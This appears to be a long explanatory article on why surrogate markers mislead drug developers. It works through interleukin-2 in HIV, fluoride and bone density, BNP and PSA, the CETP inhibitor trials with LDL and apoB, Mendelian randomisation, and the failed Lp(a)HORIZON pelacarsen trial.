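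One of the investigators' two explanations is that the extra CD4 cells don't protect patients. Antiretroviral drugs restore several kinds of CD4 cell, including effector memory cells, which are probably the ones patients need most at the time. Interleukin-2 mostly multiplies naive and central memory cells, regardless of which infection they recognise. Some of the new cells also resemble regulatory T cells, which restrain immune responses.

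The other explanation is that the cells help but the drug also does harm. In ESPRIT, 40 patients on interleukin-2 had vascular events such as blood clots, compared with 14 on antiretroviral drugs alone, a hazard ratio of 2.80 (1.53 to 5.15). Grade 4 events, the most serious category of non-fatal side effects and illnesses, were also more common with interleukin-2.

If the extra CD4 cells were useful but a separate harm from interleukin-2 cancelled out their benefit, the drug should still have reduced opportunistic diseases counted on their own. It may have done so in SILCAAT, where 49 patients developed one with interleukin-2 and 66 without it (hazard ratio 0.73, confidence interval 0.51 to 1.06). But in ESPRIT, where the gain in CD4 cells was three times as large, 68 patients developed one with interleukin-2 and 63 without it (1.05, 0.75 to 1.48). This suggests that the extra cells did little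 to prevent these diseases, at least in patients who already had plenty of them.

A smaller trial, STALWART, tested interleukin-2 in people with early HIV who were not on continuous antiretroviral treatment. *Effects of Intermittent IL-2 Alone or with Peri-Cycle Antiretroviral Therapy* reports 12 opportunistic diseases or deaths in the two interleukin-2 groups combined and one in the untreated group. The hazard ratio was 5.84, but there were so few events that the confidence interval ran from 0.76 to 45.11.

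Interleukin-2 closely resembles the new drug in the worked example, and HIV corresponds to the upstream cause. In SILCAAT and ESPRIT, HIV levels were similar in both arms, so the difference in CD4 count came from interleukin-2 acting directly on the marker.

### Bone density and sodium fluoride

After the menopause, women with low bone density break more bones. This association and experience with oestrogen, which slows the cells that break down bone, were the main reasons for using density as a marker in the 1980s. The trials that analysts later pooled to validate bone density also mostly tested drugs that slow bone loss.

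Sodium fluoride stimulates the cells that build bone, and some of the fluoride enters the bone's mineral crystals. Riggs and colleagues (1990), in *Effect of Fluoride Treatment on the Fracture Rate in Postmenopausal Women with Osteoporosis*, gave 202 women who had already had a spinal fracture either 75 mg of sodium fluoride a day or a placebo for four years. All of the women also took calcium.

Compared with placebo, fluoride increased bone density by 35 per cent in the lower spine and by 12 per cent in the neck of the thigh bone. Yet the women on fluoride had 163 new spinal fractures, against 136 on placebo, and 72 fractures elsewhere, against 24. The ratio of fractures on fluoride to fractures on placebo was 1.2 for the spine (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.95 to 1.5) and 3.0 elsewhere (1.9 to 4.8). These intervals are too narrow because they treat every fracture as independent,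 and one woman can have several.

A density scan measures how much mineral lies in the path of the beam, but bone strength also depends on where the mineral is and how well the bone is built. Fluoride added mineral mainly to the spongy interior of bones, while density in the shaft of the forearm, which is mostly hard outer bone, fell by 4 per cent. The new bone was also of poorer quality. Density is a much better guide to strength for a drug that only slows bone loss, because that drug preserves bone the body built normally.

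Pak, Sakhaee and colleagues (1995), in *Treatment of postmenopausal osteoporosis with slow-release sodium fluoride*, gave a lower dose in a slow-release form and found fewer new spinal fractures than with placebo, so fluoride does not harm bone at every dose. But a developer who chose the dose by its effect on bone density would have picked the higher one.

### Drugs that change the measurement

Fluoride really did add mineral to bone. Some drugs instead change how a marker relates to the thing it is supposed to measure.

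The heart releases a hormone called B-type natriuretic peptide (BNP) when pressure stretches its walls, so blood levels of BNP rise as heart failure gets worse. Older drugs such as enalapril lower BNP by relieving the strain on the heart. A newer combination, sacubitril/valsartan, also relieves the strain, but sacubitril blocks neprilysin, an enzyme that breaks down BNP.

The level of BNP in the blood depends on how fast the heart releases it and how fast the body removes it. If a drug reduces release by 20 per cent and removal by 35 per cent, the BNP level settles at 0.80 / 0.65, or 1.23 times its old value. A doctor who looked only at BNP would think the patient was getting worse, although the heart is under less strain.

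*Angiotensin–Neprilysin Inhibition versus Enalapril in Heart Failure* (McMurray, Packer and colleagues, 2014) compared sacubitril/valsartan with enalapril in about 8,400 patients. The new drug reduced cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions for heart failure, with a hazard ratio of 0.80 (0.73 to 0.87). But BNP was higher on the new drug than on enalapril, so using BNP as the surrogate endpoint would have wrongly favoured enalapril. NT-proBNP, a fragment that the heart releases along with BNP and that neprilysin does not break down, was lower on the new drug.

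Finasteride, a drug for enlarged prostates, makes readings of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) misleadingly low. PSA is a protein made by the prostate, and doctors use it to look for cancer and to follow its treatment. Prostate cells make PSA in response to a hormone called dihydrotestosterone. Finasteride blocks production of this hormone, and within about a year PSA falls by roughly half, whether or not the man has cancer. A reading of 3 on finasteride therefore corresponds to about 6 without it.

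Finasteride does prevent some prostate cancers. Thompson, Goodman and colleagues (2003), in *The Influence of Finasteride on the Development of Prostate Cancer*, found cancer in 18 per cent of men on the drug and 24 per cent on placebo over seven years. They needed biopsies to show this, because finasteride halves PSA even in men who do not benefit from it.

Ignoring the effect of finasteride and similar drugs on PSA may be dangerous. Sarkar, Parsons and colleagues (2019) studied about 81,000 US veterans with prostate cancer. Men who had taken one of these drugs were diagnosed a median of 3.6 years after their first raised PSA (corrected for the drug's effect), compared with 1.4 years for other men, and were more likely to die of the cancer. The study was observational, so other differences between the men may partly explain these results.

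Once doctors know the mechanism, they can easily correct both errors by measuring NT-proBNP instead of BNP and by doubling the PSA reading. No similar correction exists for the CD4 cells that interleukin-2 produces, because nobody knows how much protection each cell gives.

### HDL, LDL and the CETP inhibitors

Torcetrapib and its successors changed two cholesterol markers, LDL and HDL, and the evidence that changing the marker helps patients was much stronger for LDL. The Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration (2010) pooled 26 randomised statin trials with 170,000 participants and found that major vascular events fell by about 22 per cent for each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL. The evidence for HDL, the cholesterol carried by high-density lipoprotein particles, was mainly correlational. People with more HDL have fewer heart attacks, and HDL particles can remove cholesterol from cells,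 but no drug had been shown to prevent heart attacks by raising HDL.

Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) moves cholesterol from HDL particles to LDL and related particles. Blocking it keeps more cholesterol in HDL and less in LDL. Statins instead lower LDL by making the liver remove more LDL particles from the blood.

ILLUMINATE was the first large trial of a CETP inhibitor, torcetrapib. In *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007) gave 15,067 patients the statin atorvastatin, either alone or with torcetrapib. They ended the trial early because more patients were dying in the torcetrapib group. The hazard ratio for death from any cause was 1.58 (1.14 to 2.19).

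Dalcetrapib, the next drug in the class, raised HDL by about 30 per cent and left LDL almost unchanged. Schwartz, Olsson and colleagues (2012) tested it in dal-OUTCOMES, a trial of 15,871 patients who had recently had a heart attack or unstable angina (chest pain from a sudden shortage of blood to the heart). The drug made no clear difference to cardiovascular events. Of the four trials, this is the most direct test of raising HDL, because the drug changed little else, though the rise in HDL was modest.

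Evacetrapib had much larger effects on both markers. *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* (Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues, 2017) reports the ACCELERATE trial, which enrolled 12,092 patients, more than 96 per cent of whom were taking a statin. An independent board recommended stopping the trial because it had little chance of showing a benefit. During follow-up, 12.9 per cent of patients on evacetrapib and 12.8 per cent of those on placebo had a cardiovascular event.

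Anacetrapib was the first CETP inhibitor to prevent coronary events. *REVEAL* (Landray and Bowman, 2017) followed 30,449 patients on atorvastatin for a median of 4.1 years. Major coronary events (coronary deaths, heart attacks and procedures to reopen or bypass blocked arteries) occurred in 10.8 per cent of patients on anacetrapib and 11.8 per cent on placebo.

| Drug and trial | Change in HDL | Change in LDL | Hazard ratio for the main clinical endpoint (95% interval) |
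|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib, ILLUMINATE | +72% | −25% | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44) |
| Dalcetrapib, dal-OUTCOMES | about +30% | almost none | 1.04 (0.93 to 1.16) |
| Evacetrapib, ACCELERATE | +132 points | −37 points | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| Anacetrapib, REVEAL | +104% | −41% or −17%, depending on the method | 0.91 (0.85 to 0.97) |

(The first two rows give changes from the start of treatment. The ACCELERATE row gives the difference between the percentage changes on evacetrapib and placebo, and the REVEAL row compares levels on anacetrapib and placebo. The figure for REVEAL is a rate ratio, which reads in the same way as a hazard ratio.)

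The results are very hard to reconcile with HDL as a surrogate, because evacetrapib more than doubled HDL but did not reduce cardiovascular events. Lincoff and colleagues noted that the association between HDL and heart disease was seen mainly in studies of people who were healthy at the start, and HDL may protect less once the arteries are diseased. Evacetrapib also increased the blood's capacity to take up cholesterol from cells, which counts against another proposed explanation, that CETP inhibitors produce HDL particles that don't work properly.

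The lack of benefit from lowering LDL is more surprising, given LDL's record as a marker. From the statin trials, Lincoff and colleagues would have expected the fall in LDL to reduce major coronary events by about 15 per cent, a hazard ratio of 0.85. The trial's confidence interval for all cardiovascular events went no lower than 0.91. The researchers doubted that two years was too short to show a benefit, because patients in statin trials had begun to benefit within three to six months.

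### Two ways of measuring LDL

Part of the explanation may be that anacetrapib, like finasteride, makes a routine test misleading. Landray and Bowman reported that LDL fell by 41 per cent, or 0.7 mmol/L, when measured with a direct chemical test. In a random subset of 2,000 participants, it fell by only 17 per cent, or 0.3 mmol/L, when measured with beta-quantification, a more laborious method that physically separates the particles.

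The relation from the statin trials predicts a hazard ratio of 0.84 (0.78 to the power of 0.7) for a fall of 0.7 mmol/L, and 0.93 for a fall of 0.3. The observed ratio for major vascular events, which include strokes as well as coronary events, was 0.93 (0.88 to 0.99). If beta-quantification gives the right figure, anacetrapib therefore reduced these events about as much as a statin would for the same fall in LDL.

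The protein apolipoprotein B (apoB) provides another way to estimate the relevant change. Each LDL particle carries one molecule of it, as do the other particles that deposit cholesterol in artery walls. The apoB level therefore reflects the number of particles, while LDL cholesterol measures the cholesterol inside LDL particles. A CETP inhibitor can remove much of the cholesterol from each particle without reducing the number of particles by as large a proportion. Anacetrapib lowered apoB by 18 per cent.

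This gap had appeared before REVEAL, in DEFINE, a trial of anacetrapib in 1,623 patients. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* reports that LDL fell by 40 per cent and apoB by 21 per cent in DEFINE, where laboratories estimated LDL from other blood fats with a standard formula. The choice between LDL and apoB matters less with statins, because they remove whole particles, which lowers both.

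Landray and Bowman also plotted the REVEAL result against the statin trials using non-HDL cholesterol, the cholesterol in all particles that carry apoB. The anacetrapib result lay close to the statin pattern. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition Reduces Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* argues that CETP inhibitors protect patients by lowering apoB, and that the first three drugs failed for reasons specific to each compound. The apoB explanation fits REVEAL well, but one trial is limited evidence, and the explanation also has to fit the evacetrapib result.

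### Side effects or a failure of the marker

Defenders of a marker can always argue that it correctly reflected the drug's effect through one causal pathway and that the drug caused harm through another. This is plausible for torcetrapib, which raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt and lose potassium. According to *Obicetrapib*, researchers later traced these effects to the drug's chemical structure, and the later CETP inhibitors don't have them.

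However, the rise in blood pressure alone does not seem large enough to explain the increase in events. Ettehad, Emdin and colleagues (2016) pooled trials of blood pressure drugs and found about 20 per cent fewer major cardiovascular events for each 10 mm Hg reduction. A rise of 5.4 mm Hg should therefore increase events by about 13 per cent. Patients in ILLUMINATE started with an LDL of about 2.1 mmol/L, so a 25 per cent fall should reduce events by about 12 per cent. These two effects nearly cancel, yet events rose by 25 per cent, with a confidence interval starting at 9 per cent. Even if the true fall in LDL was less than half the reported one, the predicted increase is only about 7 per cent.

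*ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), a summary from the American College of Cardiology, reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more on torcetrapib had lower mortality than those whose pressure rose less. The rise in blood pressure could still have contributed to the deaths, because the trial did not randomise the size of the rise, and a failing heart may be unable to raise the pressure much. The aldosterone explanation has somewhat better support. Barter and colleagues found more deaths among torcetrapib patients with larger falls in potassium, as one would expect if aldosterone were responsible, although they looked for this only after seeing the results. They could not rule out harm from CETP inhibition itself.

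Evacetrapib's failure is harder to explain by toxicity. The drug raised systolic blood pressure by only 1.2 mm Hg, which Lincoff and colleagues considered too little to worsen outcomes directly. They could not exclude an unmeasured toxic effect, and they noted a slight rise in C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation that statins lower. But 231 patients on evacetrapib died, against 276 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 0.84 (0.70 to 1.00). Lincoff and colleagues treated this result as exploratory, so it is only weak evidence of a benefit, but it does make hidden toxicity less likely.

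The apoB account might explain the evacetrapib result without any toxicity. Evacetrapib lowered apoB by about 15 mg/dL relative to placebo, against 12 mg/dL for anacetrapib. Scaling the REVEAL result for major vascular events by this ratio gives a predicted hazard ratio of about 0.91, which is at the edge of the confidence interval in ACCELERATE. Patients also took evacetrapib for a median of only 26 months, and in REVEAL the benefit seemed to be greater in later years. *Long-term safety and efficacy of anacetrapib in patients with atherosclerotic vascular disease* (2021) reports that the coronary benefit continued to grow with longer follow-up.

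The difference between the two trials' results may be due to chance. If evacetrapib and anacetrapib had the same true effect on vascular events, results at least as far apart as 1.01 and 0.93 would occur about one time in six. So ACCELERATE is good evidence against the benefit predicted from its LDL results, but only weak evidence against the smaller benefit predicted from apoB.

The side-effect objection is even weaker for fluoride. The drug raised the marker by forming new bone, but that bone was poorly built, so the harm came from the same action. The objection could still hold for interleukin-2, but the opportunistic diseases in ESPRIT give it little support.

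Even where the objection is correct, the marker is still not a safe basis for approving a drug. Patients who took torcetrapib because it lowered LDL would have been worse off whichever explanation is true. The explanation matters mainly for later CETP inhibitors, which could still work if torcetrapib failed because of its chemical structure, but not if lowering LDL by blocking CETP protects nobody.

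### What each explanation predicts for obicetrapib

That next drug is obicetrapib, which the European Commission approved in September 2026 for people with high cholesterol. NewAmsterdam Pharma and Menarini Group (2026), the companies behind it in Europe, had announced in July that the EU's drug regulator recommended approval. They must still submit the final results of PREVAIL, a cardiovascular outcome trial with more than 9,500 patients (secwatch.observer, *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide*, 2026). European regulators have thus accepted LDL as a surrogate endpoint for this class before any trial has shown that obicetrapib prevents heart attacks.

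Barchart reported in June 2026 that NewAmsterdam planned an interim analysis of PREVAIL for the last quarter of 2026, with results expected in the first quarter of 2027. If the trial does not stop then, the company expects it to finish by the end of 2027.

The explanations predict different results for PREVAIL, where patients started with an LDL of around 100 mg/dL (2.6 mmol/L). In BROADWAY, an earlier trial of 2,530 patients, obicetrapib lowered LDL by about 33 per cent relative to placebo. The same percentage reduction in PREVAIL would be roughly 0.85 mmol/L. If LDL as laboratories usually measure it is a good guide to benefit however a drug lowers it, the relation seen in statin trials gives a hazard ratio of 0.81.

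On the apoB account, REVEAL, the trial of anacetrapib, is the best starting point for estimating obicetrapib's effect. Patients in REVEAL began with an LDL of only 61 mg/dL. If obicetrapib removes the same percentage of particles as anacetrapib, from patients who start with about 1.6 times as many, the 7 per cent reduction in major vascular events seen in REVEAL would become about 11 per cent.

| Explanation | Predicted hazard ratio in PREVAIL |
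|---|---|
| Usual LDL measurements are a good guide, and earlier drugs failed through side effects | about 0.81 |
| The number of apoB particles is what matters | about 0.89 |
| Lowering LDL by blocking CETP does not protect patients | about 1 |

These figures are rough, and the interim analysis may not distinguish between them. With the roughly 950 events the company originally projected for that analysis, an observed hazard ratio of 0.89 would have a confidence interval of about 0.78 to 1.01, which includes no effect. An observed ratio of 0.81 would have an interval of about 0.71 to 0.92. The company now expects substantially more events, partly because it has widened the endpoint to include all procedures to restore blood flow to the heart, not only urgent ones. Even so, a decision to continue the trial would mainly be evidence against the largest predicted benefit. It would be consistent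 with either of the other two rows, and the company has said it would tell investors only that the trial was continuing.

NewAmsterdam's executives are more optimistic. In BROADWAY, patients on obicetrapib had 21 per cent fewer cardiovascular events, but this result was exploratory, and its confidence interval of 0.54 to 1.15 is compatible with every row of the table. The executives also described encouraging trends in PREVAIL's event rate, which they can see only for both arms combined. If obicetrapib prevented 11 per cent of events, the combined rate would fall by about 5.5 per cent, but a slightly healthier group of patients could produce the same fall.

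They have also suggested that the benefit may be unusually large because obicetrapib removes small LDL particles, which they consider especially harmful. But evacetrapib reduced small, dense LDL particles by 60 to 70 per cent in earlier research, and it did not reduce the rate of cardiovascular events in ACCELERATE.

A hazard ratio near 0.81 would not prove that usual LDL measurements are reliable for this class. Obicetrapib also lowers lipoprotein(a), another particle that carries cholesterol, by 45 to 50 per cent, and PREVAIL cannot separate that effect from the effect on LDL. A final hazard ratio close to 1 with a narrow confidence interval would be easier to interpret. Defenders of the view that a fall in LDL protects patients whatever its cause would then need a third unexplained side effect, in a drug that lacks torcetrapib's known ones.

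## Genetic evidence and the failure of the first Lp(a) outcome trial

Some people are born with a slightly less active form of CETP, the protein that torcetrapib and its successors block. If blocking CETP protects the heart, these people should have fewer heart attacks. Because they never took the drug, they also can't have side effects from its chemical structure. Mendelian randomisation uses inherited differences like this as a natural experiment to estimate a marker's effect. It explained the results of the CETP inhibitor trials well. For lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), it suggested a benefit that the first outcome trial did not find.

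### How Mendelian randomisation works

A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random. Comparing people who inherited different variants is therefore a little like comparing the arms of a randomised trial. In *Association of Genetic Variants Related to CETP Inhibitors and Statins*, Ference, Kastelein and colleagues (2017) made this comparison in 102,837 people from 14 studies, 13,821 of whom had a major cardiovascular event.

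1. Choose variants in or near the gene for the drug's target, and check that they change the marker. The researchers used eight variants around the CETP gene that raise HDL, as CETP inhibitors do.
2. Give each person a score, which adds up the HDL-raising variants they carry, weighted by how much each one raises HDL.
3. Split people into two groups at the median score.
4. Compare the groups. LDL was 2.15 mg/dL lower in the high-score group, and the odds ratio for a major cardiovascular event was 0.964. (An odds ratio reads much like a hazard ratio.)
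5. Rescale the result to a standard change in the marker. The logarithm of 0.964 is −0.0367. Dividing by 2.15 and multiplying by 10 gives −0.171, which is an odds ratio of 0.843 for each 10 mg/dL of LDL.

Two of the method's three assumptions are that the variants change the marker and that the groups do not differ in other causes of heart disease. The groups could differ if, for example, a variant is more common in a population that also eats differently. Ference and colleagues adjusted for ancestry, and their two groups were almost identical in other respects, with 54.4 and 54.3 per cent having smoked and average weights of 76.9 and 76.8 kg.

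The last assumption, that the variants affect the outcome only through the marker, is the hardest to check because many genes affect more than one trait. If there are many variants, researchers can plot each one's effect on heart disease against its effect on the marker and fit a line through the points. The line should pass through the origin, because a variant that doesn't change the marker shouldn't change the risk. If it doesn't, this suggests that the variants also affect heart disease in other ways, though this test (MR-Egger regression) can miss such effects when they cancel out on average.

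CETP variants violate this assumption when LDL is the marker, because they also raise HDL. Ference and colleagues therefore compared them with variants in the genes for three other drug targets.

| Gene | Drugs that act on its product | Odds ratio per 10 mg/dL lower LDL | Odds ratio per 10 mg/dL lower apoB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CETP | CETP inhibitors | 0.843 | 0.781 |
| HMGCR | Statins | 0.834 | 0.794 |
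| PCSK9 | PCSK9 inhibitors | 0.824 | 0.787 |
| NPC1L1 | Ezetimibe | 0.839 | 0.786 |

The odds ratios are nearly the same for all four genes. If HDL protected the heart, the CETP variants should have been associated with a lower risk than the others for the same change in LDL.

### Variants and drugs are different causal routes

A gene variant changes the marker slightly, from birth and for life, whereas a heart drug usually changes it a lot for a few years, starting in late middle age. The variant is therefore not simply a small dose of the drug, and even if both act on the same protein, they are different causal routes.

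Extrapolation from the HMGCR variants suggests that people whose LDL is 1 mmol/L (38.7 mg/dL) lower throughout life have about half the odds of a major cardiovascular event. In the statin trials, the same reduction prevented only about 22 per cent of events. On a logarithmic scale, the lifelong effect is about 2.8 times as large. Researchers can allow for this difference with LDL because they have both genetic studies and drug trials.

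Studies of genetic variants also can't detect harms specific to one compound, such as torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone. Ference and colleagues added that such studies can't test what happens when a drug suddenly raises HDL to levels that hardly ever occur naturally.

### When LDL and apoB diverge

Most patients in the CETP inhibitor trials were also taking statins. To imitate this, Ference and colleagues split people into two halves by HMGCR score and looked at the effect of the CETP score within each half. A high HMGCR score corresponds to taking a statin.

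| | Change in LDL with high CETP score | Change in apoB | Odds ratio for major cardiovascular events (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low HMGCR score (like a CETP inhibitor alone) | −2.21 mg/dL | −2.06 mg/dL | 0.946 (0.921 to 0.972) |
| High HMGCR score (like a CETP inhibitor plus a statin) | −2.08 mg/dL | −0.59 mg/dL | 0.985 (0.959 to 1.012) |

LDL fell by about the same amount in both halves, but in the second half apoB and risk hardly fell. Using the odds ratios per 10 mg/dL, the 0.59 mg/dL fall in apoB in the second half predicts an odds ratio of 0.985, exactly as observed, while the 2.08 mg/dL fall in LDL predicts 0.965.

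This is fairly weak evidence on its own. The confidence interval includes 0.965, the researchers' test for a difference between the halves gave a p-value of 0.04, and only about 18,000 people had apoB measurements.

Their next analysis is much stronger. They searched the whole genome for variants that change LDL by at least twice as many mg/dL as apoB, and found 21. In data on about 61,000 people with coronary disease and 124,000 without it, these variants lowered the odds of disease by 8 per cent for each 10 mg/dL reduction in LDL. Variants that change LDL and apoB together lowered the odds by 17 per cent. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in ten million times. For each 10 mg/dL reduction in apoB, the two groups of variants lowered the odds by 23 and 21 per cent respectively, which is not a clear difference.

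ApoB is a more reliable surrogate across drug mechanisms than LDL cholesterol is. Ference and colleagues attribute this to how particles enter the artery wall and get stuck there, which depends more on how many particles are in the blood than on how much cholesterol each one holds. With statins, ezetimibe and PCSK9 inhibitors, LDL cholesterol and apoB fall together, so a developer who had seen only those three classes would have had no reason to prefer apoB.

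Before the detailed results of the anacetrapib trial REVEAL were published, Ference and colleagues suggested that the drug's benefit would be proportional to the fall in apoB, and the result fitted that forecast. They also suggested that a CETP inhibitor might work better without a statin, which no outcome trial has tested.

Genetic studies also suggest that raising HDL alone does not prevent cardiovascular disease. *Association of CETP Gene Variants With Risk for Vascular and Nonvascular Diseases* covered 151,217 Chinese adults, in whom CETP variants raised HDL without lowering LDL and had no association with cardiovascular disease. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* describes a similar result in about 10,000 Danes, whose variants changed HDL but not apoB. But variants that truncate the CETP protein have larger effects, and *Cholesteryl Ester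 Transfer Protein Inhibition Reduces Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* reports that carriers have LDL about 12 mg/dL lower and 30 per cent lower odds of coronary disease. The lower odds are consistent with the difference in LDL alone.

### Lp(a) before the trial

Lp(a) is an LDL-like particle with an extra protein, apolipoprotein(a), attached. Genes account for about 90 per cent of the differences in Lp(a) between people, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Diet, exercise and the usual cholesterol drugs do little to lower it. People with high Lp(a) have more heart attacks, as do people who inherit variants that raise it.

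No earlier drug class had shown that lowering Lp(a) helps patients. *Five Trials, Five Different Questions* notes that no completed outcome trial had tested a drug aimed at Lp(a). Researchers therefore had no trial-level association to rely on, whereas they had one for LDL. The first trial tested whether a finding would transfer from inherited variation to a drug, rather than from one drug class to another.

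Forecasting the trial's result from genetic data required converting the effect of a lifelong difference in Lp(a) into the effect of a few years of treatment. Burgess, Ference and colleagues (2018) used the conversion for LDL. They found that genetic variants lowering Lp(a) by 10 mg/dL reduced the odds of coronary disease by 5.8 per cent, while variants lowering LDL by the same amount reduced them by 14.5 per cent. If short treatment provides the same share of the lifelong benefit for both, a drug would have to lower Lp(a) by about 100 mg/dL to help as much as lowering LDL by 1 mmol/L.

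Other estimates were more hopeful. Blaha (2026), in *What's on the HORIZON with Lp(a)*, estimated that preventing about 20 per cent of events would require a reduction of 66 to 90 mg/dL. Epocrates reported an estimate of 50 mg/dL for five years, with a range of 27 to 138 mg/dL.

### Lp(a)HORIZON

Pelacarsen is a short strand of modified genetic material that binds to the messenger RNA for apolipoprotein(a), so the liver makes less of the protein. Cho, Nicholls and colleagues published the results of its outcome trial in November 2026. *Lp(a) HORIZON Shows Pelacarsen Lowers Lp(a) 78% But Not Cardiovascular Events* (Campbell, 2026) gives the main figures.

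The trial randomised 8,350 patients in 42 countries to a monthly injection of pelacarsen or placebo and analysed 8,322 of them. All had an Lp(a) of at least 70 mg/dL and a previous heart attack, a previous ischaemic stroke (one caused by a blocked artery) or symptoms from narrowed arteries in the limbs. Their average age was about 60. The main clinical endpoint combined cardiovascular death, heart attack, ischaemic stroke and urgent procedures to restore blood flow to the heart.

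After 12 months, Lp(a) had fallen by 78.4 per cent on pelacarsen and 3.2 per cent on placebo. Median follow-up was 4.7 years.

| Outcome | Pelacarsen | Placebo | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main clinical endpoint | 12.3% | 12.1% | 1.02 (0.90 to 1.15) |
| Main clinical endpoint, patients with Lp(a) of 90 mg/dL or more | | | 1.00 (0.87 to 1.15) |
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke | 10.2% | 10.1% | 1.01 (0.88 to 1.16) |
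| Death from any cause | 5.7% | 5.9% | 0.98 (0.82 to 1.17) |

Steven Nissen, the cardiologist who led the study, told NPR that the result was a shock (*A promising new medicine against heart disease fails unexpectedly*, 2026).

The forecasts all predicted a larger benefit than the trial found. Median Lp(a) at 12 months was 64 nmol/L on pelacarsen and 233 nmol/L on placebo. The difference of 169 nmol/L is roughly 75 mg/dL, though the conversion is inexact because Lp(a) particles vary in size. For that difference, the method of Burgess and colleagues predicts a hazard ratio of about 0.83, Blaha's range gives 0.78 to 0.83, and the estimate from epocrates gives 0.72. Even the pessimistic end of the epocrates estimate, 138 mg/dL, predicts 0.89, which is just outside the trial's confidence interval.

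There is little sign that a harmful side effect cancelled out a benefit of pelacarsen, as some people argue happened with torcetrapib. Pelacarsen caused more influenza-like reactions than placebo, and 19 patients taking it had anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), compared with none on placebo. Neither is an obvious cause of enough heart attacks to offset a benefit. Serious adverse events were slightly less common on pelacarsen (37.3 per cent) than on placebo (41.1 per cent).

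### Why pelacarsen might have failed

**Many patients stopped treatment early**, 35.1 per cent in the pelacarsen group compared with 18.3 per cent on placebo. If all of the pelacarsen patients who stopped had done so on the first day and got no benefit, a true hazard ratio of 0.83 would have shown up as about 0.89 (0.65 × 0.83 + 0.35). Most presumably stopped later, so the real dilution was smaller. Stopping early could have hidden a modest benefit, but it doesn't by itself explain a hazard ratio of 1.02.

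Lowering Lp(a) further than pelacarsen did would make a large difference only if there is a threshold below which Lp(a) suddenly stops doing harm. The trial can't rule out such a threshold, but nothing in its results points to one. Some newer drugs lower Lp(a) by 95 per cent, and BioPharma Dive reports the view that "deeper Lp(a) inhibition" might succeed. In the trial's patients, a 95 per cent reduction would have been about 224 nmol/L, only a third more than pelacarsen achieved. If benefit is proportional to the reduction, even the most favourable hazard ratio compatible with the trial, 0.90, would improve only to about 0.87.

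**Other risks were already under control.** Median LDL at the start was only 65 mg/dL, and 78 per cent of patients took high-intensity statins. Stein reports in *When the First Trial Fools Us* that about 56 per cent took ezetimibe and 11 per cent a PCSK9 inhibitor. The trial still had enough events, because it continued until it reached 1,014, slightly more than the 993 planned. Good control of other risks could therefore explain the result only if Lp(a) does much less harm in people whose other risks are low. The cardiologist Kausik Ray raised this possibility in an interview with Campbell (2026), *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*. He suggested that Lp(a) may affect how stable arterial plaques are rather than how large they grow, and may matter most while new plaque is forming.

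The benefit of CETP variants largely disappeared in people who also had statin-like variants. Researchers could run a similar analysis for Lp(a) by checking whether the variants that raise it do less harm in people who inherited low LDL.

**Treatment may have been too short or too late.** Almudena Castro, a cardiologist quoted in SMC España's *Presentan los resultados fallidos del primer ensayo clínico* (2026), distinguishes between being born with high Lp(a) and lowering it at 60, when plaques have formed. Cho and colleagues offer a similar explanation. But patients of that age who start a statin also have plaques, and they benefit within months. For this explanation to hold, Lp(a) would have to differ from LDL in this respect.

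Having Lp(a) 75 mg/dL lower throughout life is associated with about 36 per cent lower odds of coronary disease. For that to be compatible with a hazard ratio of 0.90 or higher after about five years, the lifelong effect must be more than four times the treatment effect on a logarithmic scale. For statins, the ratio is 2.8. If we also assume the worst about patients who stopped early, the required ratio falls to about 2.7. The genetic studies and the trial can therefore just be reconciled without treating Lp(a) as a special case, but only by combining the most favourable end of the confidence interval with an extreme assumption about who took the drug.

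**Lp(a) is less causal than the genetic studies suggested.** The variants may raise risk partly in some way that pelacarsen does not reverse, which would violate the third assumption of Mendelian randomisation. Lp(a) could still be harmful. Each Lp(a) particle contains one molecule of apoB, so removing 169 nmol/L of Lp(a) lowers apoB by at most about 9 mg/dL. In REVEAL, a 12 mg/dL fall in apoB was accompanied by 7 per cent fewer major vascular events. If an Lp(a) particle is as harmful as an LDL particle, pelacarsen should have prevented about 5 per cent of events, which is well within the trial's confidence interval. The trial is evidence against an Lp(a) particle being several times more harmful than an LDL particle, at least over five years in patients like these.

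The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that the researchers still urge everyone to have their Lp(a) tested, because the level helps identify people at high risk.

### What the remaining trials could show

Three other drugs are in outcome trials. Olpasiran and lepodisiran are small interfering RNAs, which make liver cells destroy the messenger RNA for apolipoprotein(a). Both have lowered Lp(a) by more than 90 per cent, and they last longer than pelacarsen. The American College of Cardiology's *ALPACA* (2025) describes a trial of 320 people in which researchers measured lepodisiran's effect from 60 to 180 days after an injection. Muvalaplin, a pill that stops the Lp(a) particle from forming, has lowered Lp(a) by about 85 per cent.

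The olpasiran trial enrolled patients with established disease, as Lp(a)HORIZON did. The lepodisiran trial also includes people at risk of a first cardiovascular event, so it can test earlier treatment.

| Result | Explanation it would favour |
|---|---|
| Olpasiran clearly prevents events in patients with established disease | Pelacarsen lowered Lp(a) too little, or too many patients stopped taking it |
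| Lepodisiran prevents first events but not repeat events | Pelacarsen came too late |
| Lepodisiran works only in people with high LDL, whether or not they have had an event | Good background treatment hid the benefit |
| A benefit appears only after five years or more | Lp(a)HORIZON was too short |
| None of the drugs prevents events, including first events | Lp(a) is less causal than the genetic studies suggested |

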